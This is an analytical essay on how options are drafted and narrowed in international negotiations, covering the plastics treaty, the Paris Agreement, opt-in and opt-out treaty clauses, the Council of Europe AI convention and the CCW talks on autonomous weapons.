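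| Text | Strongest option on production | Weakest option on production |
|---|---|---|
| Options paper, April 2023 | Moratorium on new plastic | Tracking and reporting |
| Zero draft, September 2023 | Common reduction target binding each country | Each country decides how much to reduce |
| Revised draft, December 2023 | Common reduction target binding each country | No article |
| Chair's non-paper, October 2024 | A process to gather information | The same |
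| Chair's Text, December 2024 | Global target, to be set later | No article |
| Chair's draft, 13 August 2025 | No article | The same |
| Chair's revision, 15 August 2025 | A statement that current levels are unsustainable | The same |
| Revised aid, November 2026 | Scope excludes limits on quantity | Scope excludes production entirely |

For supporters of a limit, a treaty that explicitly excludes the subject is worse than one that doesn't mention it. Governments could add the Montreal Protocol to the Vienna Convention because nothing in the convention ruled out limits on chemicals. A plastics treaty that excluded production from its scope would be much harder to extend with production limits, because members would first have to amend it.

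The wording is still open. Cordano told the Associated Press that the differences were solvable and that he had tried to write something everyone could work with (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). About 100 countries still want the treaty to address the growth of production, and the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that only deals with waste. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production. Formal talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

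### How the Paris text grew and shrank

Climate negotiators went through a similar cycle in 2015, but they reached an agreement. In Lima in December 2014, they had a list of possible elements just under 40 pages long. When they met in Geneva in February, the two co-chairs, Ahmed Djoghlaf of Algeria and Daniel Reifsnyder of the United States, let governments add anything they thought was missing. Nobody removed anything, and the text more than doubled in length. The new text had the advantage of including every government's position, and it also satisfied a legal rule that governments must receive a proposed protocol six months before they adopt it.

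| Version | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|
| Lima elements, December 2014 | Just under 40 |
| Geneva negotiating text, February 2015 | 86 |
| Co-chairs' draft, early October | 20 |
| After the Bonn session, late October | More than 50 |
| Draft handed to the French presidency, 5 December | 48 |
| Presidency's first draft, 9 December | 29 |
| Adopted text, 12 December | 31 |

In June delegates tried to shorten the text themselves and cut about one page. Merging two paragraphs takes the consent of everyone who wrote them, and a government that gives up its own wording early gets nothing in return. Delegates therefore asked the co-chairs to shorten it. The co-chairs' October draft was less than a quarter as long, but when delegates met in Bonn, developing countries objected that it left out their main proposals, especially on finance. Delegates reinserted the material they wanted, and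 the text grew to more than 50 pages.

Negotiators made the lasting cuts to the options in Paris. On 5 December delegates handed their draft to the French presidency. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister leading it, asked pairs of ministers, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country, to find out what governments could accept on each of the hardest questions. The presidency issued new drafts on 9 and 10 December that still showed the main remaining options, then a clean text without them. Just before the agreement was adopted without a vote on 12 December, American officials noticed that the text used "shall" instead of the "should" they expected in the sentence on developed countries cutting emissions across their whole economies. A binding "shall" might have required approval by the US Senate. The secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction,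 and nobody stopped the adoption.

Governments that wanted 1.5°C got it into the temperature goal, so the presidency did not simply choose the weakest option in each article. These governments did worse on emissions. The draft of 9 December still contained options for cutting global emissions by 40–70% or 70–95% by 2050, compared with 2010. The final text had no percentage, only the aim of balancing emissions and removals. The temperature goal was collective and obliged no particular country to make a given cut, while the missing percentages would have made it easier to hold governments to account.

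### What the French had that Vayas lacked

Governments gave the climate co-chairs a mandate to cut the text and requested the October draft, even though many then disliked it. In the plastics talks, the committee told the secretariat in 2023 to compile proposals without changing them, and ended its Nairobi session without asking the chair to prepare a first draft, as EIA's *Global Plastics Treaty* (2024) notes. Vayas's later texts therefore looked to many delegates like his own initiative. This can be only part of the explanation, because the co-chairs' text failed in Bonn despite their mandate.

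Trust probably mattered more. Fabius replaced text in stages, and delegates could see which options remained from one draft to the next. In Geneva, negotiators on finance had just welcomed a simplified text from the leaders of their own drafting group when Vayas's draft replaced it. One experienced delegate called this "jarring". Both chairs gave governments only two or three days to react, so time does not explain the difference.

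The climate talks also had a firmer deadline. Governments had agreed in 2011 to finish by 2015. Some 150 heads of state and government came to the opening in Paris, and a failure would have embarrassed them personally. Plastics negotiators aimed to finish by the end of 2024, but when they missed that date they arranged another session. Each extension makes the next deadline less convincing, and a government that wants a better text loses little by waiting again.

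Because countries set their own targets for Paris, governments could also judge fairly well in advance what the agreement would cost them. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the second production option in the plastics zero draft had nearly the same structure, a global target with national targets beneath it, and oil producers rejected it along with the others. They objected to the treaty covering production at all. The Paris Agreement avoids a similar dispute because it deals with emissions and never mentions oil, coal or gas. If it had tried to limit how much oil countries could extract, the French would have faced an argument much like the one over plastic.

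Finally, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, had reached a deal before Paris, announcing their climate targets together in November 2014. No such deal preceded the plastics talks, and by 2025 the United States openly opposed production limits, so even a skilful chair with a clear mandate might have failed in Geneva.

### Does a full range of options protect strong measures?

The argument for keeping every option is that a strong measure needs time to gain supporters, and a chair who wants quick agreement will be tempted to drop it first. The production limit fits this argument fairly well. It stayed in the text for the first two years, while more countries spoke up for it. When Vayas left it out in October 2024, its supporters could point to the compilation, which still contained their proposals, and he restored an article on it within a month. The 1.5°C goal also benefited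 because nobody could cut options from the text early.

However, the rule protected weak options just as well. The proposal to exclude raw polymers from the treaty's scope appeared in Busan, was absent from the Chair's Text, and returned in similar form in 2026. The "no text" option was never removed. A rule against deleting options favours the side that is happier with no decision, which here was the opponents of a limit.

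The menu itself may also have done little to keep the production limit under negotiation. When Vayas dropped the limit a second time, in August 2025, more than 80 governments protested within hours. A coalition that large could have revived it with any document or none. The full range of options was probably more useful to supporters in 2023, when they were less organised and the chair's draft gave them three versions to support.

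The provision stayed in the text until 2025, but it also became weaker. The moratorium disappeared after five months, before delegates had negotiated any wording. The common target binding each country became a global target, and then a promise to set one later. A country that accepted the December 2024 version would have committed to much less than under the first option of the zero draft.

### Do talks settle on the weak option?

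GAIA, a network of groups that oppose waste incineration, wrote to Cordano that the choices in his aid "consistently favor the lowest common denominator". The drafts support this view. The weak position on production was absent at first, then became one option, and then became the only content on production in the chair's text. The text on chemicals also weakened. The August 2025 draft removed references to chemicals of concern, and the 2026 revision mentions them only as a bracketed criterion for identifying problematic products.

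But drafts are written to attract agreement, and these did not. In the five-state example, State 2 could hold out for a weak text because every other state preferred it to nothing. In Geneva, many of the most ambitious governments refused to settle for a weak text. Some delegates questioned the use of a clause permitting national measures that countries could take anyway, and others feared that a weak treaty would "entrench the status quo for decades to come". If enough governments reject any text that omits production, and enough others reject any text that covers it, the acceptable range is empty and no arrangement of options can produce consensus.

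The ambitious governments may be bluffing. They have strong reasons to say they will reject a weak treaty, and they cannot prove they mean it until someone offers them a final text. Panama said in Busan that "we did not accept a weak treaty here, and we never will", but the EU said in Geneva that the perfect must not be the enemy of the good. If a treaty on waste and product design passes in Nairobi in 2027, the claim about weak options will look right, although the treaty will have taken longer than expected.

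Negotiators in Paris settled on a weak form of commitment and a strong collective goal. This suggests a narrower version of the claim, that weak options tend to win where the text sets what a particular country must do, and strong ones have a better chance where it states what everyone hopes to achieve. The plastics record is consistent with that, since the only concession on production in Vayas's last draft was a description of the problem.

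### Would voting have saved the plastics treaty?

Rule 38.1 of the committee's draft rules of procedure allows a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort. Governments never settled whether it applies. They argued about it for much of the Paris session in 2023, then recorded their disagreement in a statement. India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and others demanded in Busan that nobody invoke the rule, and delegates agreed to proceed on that basis.

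Those who wanted a vote argue that a handful of producers blocked what most countries supported. Colombia said in Geneva that a small number of states "simply do not want an agreement", Fiji blamed an "overreliance on consensus", and South Africa asked for a mechanism to break deadlocks. But a two-thirds vote would be closer than this suggests. About 100 countries support action on production, and 122 votes would be needed if all 183 states that took part in Geneva voted. Abstentions do not count, however, so 100 votes in favour would be enough if no more than 50 states voted against.

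Opponents of voting say that consensus gives a treaty legitimacy, and that their side represents half of the world's population. A more practical problem is that a vote cannot make any country join the treaty. The United States, for example, was outvoted at the law of the sea conference and never joined the convention. If the countries in favour made 30% of the world's new plastic and agreed to cut their output by 40%, the world total would fall by 12%, or by less if factories elsewhere made up some of the difference.

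Supporters of a vote can answer that importing countries could press countries outside the treaty to join through trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. Such restrictions would be harder to apply to plastic than to CFCs, because so many traded goods contain plastic.

The threat of a vote might have helped more than a vote itself. Under consensus, a government that opposes production limits compares the text with no treaty. If it expects to lose a vote, it compares the text with a treaty that others will write without it, and it may prefer to bargain. That threat was never credible in these talks, because the first vote would have been about whether voting was allowed. At Geneva, 120 countries proposed a two-thirds rule, but for decisions by the treaty's members after it enters into force. Such a rule would let members strengthen a modest treaty later over the objections of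 a few, which may explain why the opponents of production limits resisted it too.

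## Defaults, opt-ins and opt-outs in the treaty text

The plastics negotiators have been trying to agree on one production rule for every member. Negotiators can also write a treaty that lets each state choose between options when it joins. They usually do this in one of four ways, which differ in what a state has to do and in what applies if it does nothing.

| Form | How it works | Default |
|---|---|---|
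| Opt-in clause | A state files a declaration accepting an obligation | Not bound |
| Opt-out clause | A state files a declaration declining an obligation | Bound |
| Reservation | On joining, a state excludes or modifies a provision, unless the treaty forbids this | Bound |
| Optional protocol | A state ratifies a separate treaty attached to the main one | Not bound |

An opt-in and an opt-out give a government the same two choices, and either choice requires at most one letter. A government that cared only about the consequences of accepting an obligation would decide the same way under both. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith found that governments often decide differently depending on which one a treaty uses.

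### Accepting the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. Many treaties invite states to consent in advance to the court hearing any dispute about the treaty. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) examined treaties that let states opt in to the court's jurisdiction and treaties that let them opt out. *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* (Hyvarinen) reports that 80% of states kept the court's jurisdiction under opt-out clauses, while only a small percentage accepted it under opt-in clauses. Only the Netherlands, out of nearly 200 parties, had used the opt-in clause in the 1992 UN climate convention.

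A default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever applies if one does nothing, would produce this pattern. Suppose that, of 100 states, 20 would file a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, 20 would file one declining it, and 60 would file nothing. The court would then have jurisdiction over 20 states under an opt-in clause and 80 under an opt-out clause.

Psychologists have found that people tend to favour an option presented as the status quo, and Galbraith thinks a similar bias explains how states behave. But a government can also have sensible reasons to follow the default. A declaration takes staff time and may need clearance from several ministries or a vote in parliament. Publicly rejecting a court also looks worse than never accepting it. The default could therefore matter a great deal even if no government is making a mistake.

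A more serious objection is that these clauses were not assigned to treaties at random. Drafters may write an opt-out where they expect most states to accept the court's jurisdiction, and an opt-in where they expect most to refuse. UN counter-terrorism conventions generally use opt-outs, while UN environmental conventions generally use opt-ins. If governments are more willing to be sued over terrorism than over the environment, acceptance rates would differ even if the form of the clause had no effect.

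Galbraith accounted for other possible influences and still concluded that form matters "enormously". The size of the gap supports this, since many of the same governments were deciding on the same court. General hostility to the court cannot fully explain the climate convention result either, because more than 70 states have accepted its jurisdiction over disputes in general. However, some of those states may have seen no need to accept it again for one treaty. Statistical controls also remove only the differences that researchers can measure, and it is hard to measure how willing governments already were when they wrote the clause. The default probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison cannot show how much.

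### Optional protocols

Galbraith also compared opt-in clauses with optional protocols in human rights treaties. Several of these treaties let people complain to a UN committee that a government has violated their rights, if that government has accepted the procedure. States generally joined optional protocols at much higher rates than they used opt-in clauses. For example, the UN General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention on racial discrimination within a year of each other. About two-thirds of the parties to the covenant have joined its protocol on complaints, but only about a third of the parties to the convention have accepted complaints under its opt-in clause.

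A likely explanation for this difference is that protocols attract more attention than opt-in clauses. A protocol has its own name, signing ceremony and list of members, so campaigners can easily ask why a government is missing from the list. An opt-in clause is one paragraph in a long treaty, and a government that has already ratified the treaty may never look at the clause again. The default cannot explain the difference, because a state that does nothing stays outside the procedure in both cases. Nor can paperwork, since ratifying a protocol usually takes more work than filing a declaration.

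Galbraith therefore advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to avoid opt-in clauses and instead use opt-outs or rely on ordinary reservations, with optional protocols as a last resort. She also suggests that research on how people choose may support treaties built on pledges. Hyvarinen is doubtful, because the climate pledges that governments had made by then were inadequate, and the laboratory experiments on pledge-and-review give little reason for optimism.

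Counting acceptances can also exaggerate what an opt-out achieves, because the states that opt out are those with the strongest objections, and their consent may matter most. China and the United States, for example, both declined the court's jurisdiction under the UN Convention against Torture. If a treaty is mainly meant to constrain a few powerful states, a default that binds only indifferent states adds little.

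### Listing open sectors or closed ones

Trade agreements covering services such as banking, transport and telecommunications offer a second test. In these agreements, governments promise to open service sectors to foreign suppliers using either a positive list, which opens only the sectors named, or a negative list, which opens every sector except those named. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty that took effect in 1995, mainly uses positive lists, while the North American Free Trade Agreement used negative ones.

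In principle, the two methods can produce identical commitments. A government that wants to open 60 of 100 sectors can list those 60 as open or the other 40 as exceptions. But negotiators argue intensely about which kind of list to use, and often spend more time on this than on the sectors themselves, according to Broude's *Playing the Negotiated Choice Architecture Game*, which draws on work with the former negotiator Shai Moses.

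Part of the explanation is practical. The United States was comfortable with negative lists because it had used them in North America, whereas the European Union would have had to compile one at considerable expense. Broude also suggests a psychological explanation. People often work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. A negotiator who starts with an empty positive list may regard each sector added as a loss, while one who starts from full openness may regard each exception as a gain. The first would tend to open fewer sectors, even if both governments had the same interests. This explanation depends on the second negotiator accepting full openness as the real starting point, which a ministry that has protected its banks for decades may not do.

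The default also covers sectors that nobody has thought about. Governments wrote their first World Trade Organization lists in the early 1990s, before cloud computing was an industry. A service that fits none of the listed sectors stays closed under a positive list but is open under a negative one, unless the government has reserved the right to restrict new services. This difference follows from the legal rules even if negotiators have no bias toward the default, and it matters most where technology changes quickly.

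Broude acknowledges that it is hard to show that negative lists lead to more open markets. There are few services agreements outside the World Trade Organization, and they differ in many other ways. The types of list also overlap, since under the 1995 agreement a state lists the sectors it opens and then the restrictions it will keep within them. The services case is therefore only weak evidence that the default affects how far markets open, though it is good evidence that negotiators believe it does.

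That belief can still affect a treaty, because negotiators who expect a default to stick will fight for the one that suits them. An employer that automatically enrols its staff in a pension plan is designing a choice for other people, whereas treaty negotiators design choices that their own governments will face, and often the same officials will make the decisions. Broude describes them as both the architects and the inhabitants of the choice. In the talks on a Trade in Services Agreement, which a group of World Trade Organization members began in 2013, the main worry was that the lists would determine the agreement's ambition in advance. The negotiators combined a negative list for the duty to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike with a positive list for access to markets. The talks stopped in 2016, so this combination never took effect.

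Broude praises Galbraith's work, but this argument makes her results harder to interpret. If governments know that opt-ins attract few acceptances, those that intend to refuse an obligation will insist on an opt-in, so opt-in clauses will appear mostly in treaties where acceptance would have been low under any rule.

### How the AI convention came to offer a choice

The Council of Europe negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty requires governments to make sure AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The hardest dispute was over whether it should apply to private companies as well as public authorities.

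The early drafts offered no alternatives on whether the treaty would cover private actors. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the committee's chair prepared in January, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By June, the United States was leading a push to exclude private companies, according to the Euractiv article *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*. The chair's next version, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dropped the reference to private actors but kept a general clause broad enough to include them. Three rival options appeared only after the committee's second reading, in the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December.

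| Text | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, January 2023 | Covered on the same terms as public authorities |
| Working draft, July 2023 | Covered by a general clause that does not mention them |
| December 2023, option A | The same |
| December 2023, option B | Direct application only to public authorities and those acting for them; states take "appropriate steps" on companies |
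| December 2023, option C | Covered, but states address the risks from companies "progressively" |
| Adopted text, 2024 | States must address the risks from companies and declare how they will do so |

The December draft does not attribute the options to particular governments, but other sources describe the main positions. According to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain wanted an opt-in for private companies and threatened not to sign a treaty that covered them automatically. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted to cover the public and private sectors by default. It then offered a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations, according to the National Law Review. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which represents national parliaments,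 also said the treaty should cover private actors.

The opt-in and opt-out proposals differed in more than the default. Either would have let Washington exempt American companies, which is why this looks like the fight over defaults that Broude describes. But a time-limited opt-out would eventually have expired and left the companies covered, so the American side had a substantive reason to reject it even if it expected no default effect.

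*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews about the negotiations. The American negotiators had no comprehensive federal AI law to guide them and did not want to get ahead of Congress, so they pressed for a treaty limited to governments' own use of AI. The European Commission and many EU members, including Germany and France, valued broad participation over an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious text because the EU's AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the convention required.

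The United States was an observer with no vote in the committee, but it had great influence because European governments wanted the country with the leading AI companies to join. They treated it much like one of Underdal's pivotal states, whose consent is necessary for an agreement.

### What the adopted text requires

Article 3 of the adopted convention (Council of Europe, 2024) applies all the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to these actors or by "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

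The wording combines options B and C from December. As in option B, the convention applies directly only to the public sector. The phrase about addressing risks and impacts is close to the one in option C but omits the word "progressively". Option C also required states to act "in accordance with the requirements" of the convention, while this wording requires conformity with its object and purpose, which is a looser standard.

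The Berlin research institute GPPi (2026) calls this an opt-in under which each state decides "whether, and how" to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. This is accurate for the detailed obligations, which apply to companies only if a state chooses to extend them. But it slightly understates a party's remaining duty, because a party cannot lawfully do nothing about private AI. The text also requires an explicit choice, so silence does not count as one. This should weaken the default effect, although a vague reference to "other appropriate measures" takes less work than applying five chapters of a treaty.

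Governments get a broader exemption for national security, and they don't have to declare that they are using it, as they do when they choose weaker rules for companies. Three of the four versions of the exemption in the December draft covered only "essential" national security interests. The adopted text omits that word and lets states exclude AI activities "related to" protecting their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

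### Did the choice bring more states in?

The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including all five governments that had demanded an opt-in for companies. The signatories are the European Union, 15 member states of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States.

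Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, so by that count it was still four short. Only three signatories had made declarations about private companies:

- **Norway** will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them.
- **Ukraine** will take other appropriate measures.
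- **The European Union** will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act.

The other 18 have not necessarily refused, since a state can wait until ratification to declare its choice.

GPPi considers the compromises on companies and national security "politically necessary to secure broad participation". This is plausible given the five governments' threats, but those governments had good reason to exaggerate how firmly they would refuse. The compromises have also secured only signatures so far. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet decided whether to ratify it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not have to carry out its obligations. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and it has never ratified the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, which it also signed.

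It is harder to judge how much depth the convention lost, because that depends on what each state would have done if it had covered companies automatically. The EU probably gave up very little at home, because its declaration relies on a law it had already passed. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, the convention therefore adds almost nothing to how the EU regulates companies. If the United States would have stayed outside a stronger treaty, the weaker text did not reduce regulation of American companies either.

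The clearest loss would come from states that would have accepted a stronger treaty but chose the weaker option because it was available. Ukraine may be an example. As a candidate for EU membership, it had reasons to join a European treaty on almost any terms, yet it declined to apply the detailed obligations to companies. But candidates must adopt EU law before they join, so Ukraine may end up regulating companies much as its neighbours do.

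The evidence so far suggests that the choice gave up some depth without increasing participation. This assessment would change if Britain, Canada or Japan ratified, particularly if they applied the convention's obligations to companies. If they instead declared that their existing laws were appropriate measures, the convention would gain members but change little about how they regulate AI companies.

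## Autonomous weapons: from policy options to a weakened mandate

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus and last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons took place from 2014 to 2016, before a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over.

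### From four options to one rolling text

In August 2018 the group's report sorted governments' proposals into four categories:

- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations
- a political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control over the use of force
- further discussion of how people and machines should interact, with practical measures to help states comply with existing law
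- no further legal measures, because international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already applies in full

The report recommended none of the options. Opponents of new rules had the easiest task, since existing law would still apply if the group agreed on nothing. Supporters of the other options kept proposing them. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument. In 2022, the United States and five allies submitted a paper on principles and good practices, one of the proposals in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

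Many governments gradually came to favour a "two-tier approach", in which a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. For example, a navy could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, subject to limits on where and how long it operates. It could not use a weapon whose effects its operators could not anticipate. Governments that disliked a total ban could support this approach, as could many that wanted one.

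The two-tier approach did not settle whether the rules would be binding. In 2023 the CCW's parties set that question aside by asking the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then wrote a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, updates in March and May 2025, and new wording for the definition that September.

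The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts, which define the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, set out prohibitions and limits on use, call for legal reviews and testing, and assign responsibility to people rather than machines. Most of the prohibitions restate existing law. For instance, states may not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which was already illegal. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, such rules have almost no depth. The text goes further in asking states not to make or buy unlawful systems, to confine weapons to a defined area and to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

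### What the September 2026 report had lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The table uses Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and delegates' accounts to compare the report with the December text.

| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
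|---|---|---|
| Definition | Includes weapons that can be used without killing anyone | Refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Making, buying and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain", with a small exception for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Body of law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
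| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Systems that change their own mission parameters | No significant changes without human intervention | Removed |

The chair, in den Bosch, cut the paragraph on making and buying weapons on 3 September, with a day and a half left. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. He feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. Because he declined to offer this weaker option, the text had no provision on the subject, though he suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but did not block the text. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive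 basis" and warned against further deletions.

More deletions followed. In January, participants in informal consultations had complained that wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will. At least some of it seems to have been restored, because on 3 September Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the chair's draft. But Human Rights Watch reports that the final text mentions none of the three, and attributes much of the weakening to Russia and the United States.

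The wording on human control also changed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had argued that "human control" was a new term that humanitarian law did not require and that governments understood differently. The US delegation wanted the group to spell out existing rules in detail. The final report affirms that complying with the law requires both control and human judgement, and the US delegation afterwards praised those paragraphs. Panama complained that practical guidance on applying the two ideas was missing.

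One change may have broadened the text. The December definition covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the final one covers components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disagrees. In a network where any sensor can pass a target to any weapon, the new wording might make ordinary sensors part of a weapon system, and governments might then have to review the sensors' legality. It is unclear whether governments intended this.

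The rolling text also gave supporters of a treaty something specific to endorse. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose above 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. This shows that a concrete draft can help a coalition organise, but it is weaker evidence that the draft changed anyone's mind, since campaigners already counted about 130 countries in favour of a treaty. The governments most opposed to negotiations, which could veto them, did not join.

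### What governments wanted from the review conference

The group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would follow. Governments' positions were already clear, partly from a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law was enough, that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It also called the CCW the best forum and considered talks anywhere else counterproductive.

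The United States preferred voluntary measures. Its delegation wanted a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and to let states exchange practices. It argued that the technology was changing quickly and that governments had not had time to settle the legal questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting, the United States largely favoured leaving controls to individual states.

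China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. In 2022 it had proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, those that, among other traits, cannot be stopped once launched and can learn and expand their own functions. Such a ban would probably not cover most weapons now under development, which may explain why China could support rules more easily than Russia could.

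Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Austria argued that the technology was spreading too fast for more discussion and that, without common rules, each government would interpret the law in its own way. Panama suggested that if the conference merely extended the old mandate, it should limit the group to five days of meetings, which would have made an extension less comfortable for governments that wanted to talk without negotiating.

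Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also demanded a one-year deadline. It argued that states had already talked for a decade and that binding rules would reduce harm to civilians, and it urged states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted binding rules to include a ban on systems that target people directly (ICRC, 2026, working paper). Such a ban would have had considerable depth, but the December text had not included one.

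On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, circulated a draft mandate for states to negotiate a protocol by 2028. It gave them 15 days a year for two years, five more in total than the seven-state plan. Six days later a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument", without specifying a protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

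### The wording at the November conference

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but later that week a clear majority supported Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a campaign's count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The table follows the mandate's wording as recorded in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold openly favours a treaty but gives specific wording and times.

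| Time | Wording of the mandate |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | In brackets: "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
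| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

On Thursday delegates also argued about the purpose of the new rules and produced a sentence under which the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". If states had adopted that wording, even a binding protocol might have changed little. Nobody seemed sure what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

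Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions during the last night. By 2:00 on Saturday they had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

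Under the final mandate, the expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards, and again by consensus, whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which was limited to elements of an instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

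### Did the weaker options lower the result?

The simplest explanation is that the vetoes decided the outcome. Russia had opposed new restrictions in September, voted against negotiations in October and arrived without instructions to accept them. If Moscow preferred no mandate to a treaty mandate, then a treaty mandate could not have won consensus, however the options were chosen or ordered.

The origin of the weaker wording supports this view. "Consider and formulate" came from the group's 2023 mandate, which every party had already agreed to. Schialer had left it out of his draft, but any delegate could put it back. As in the plastics talks, one objection could put a word in brackets, so starting from a single text did little to protect the stronger wording.

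There is also reason to think that the options left the majority with a weaker text than it could have won. Russia had said it wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. If the conference had failed, supporters of a treaty could have taken the subject to the General Assembly or started their own negotiations. Russia might therefore have preferred the 2:00 text to no agreement. But each refusal that night had brought a weaker text, which gave Russia a good reason to refuse again. Nobody tested how much Russia would accept by offering a final text and letting the conference fail if Russia refused it.

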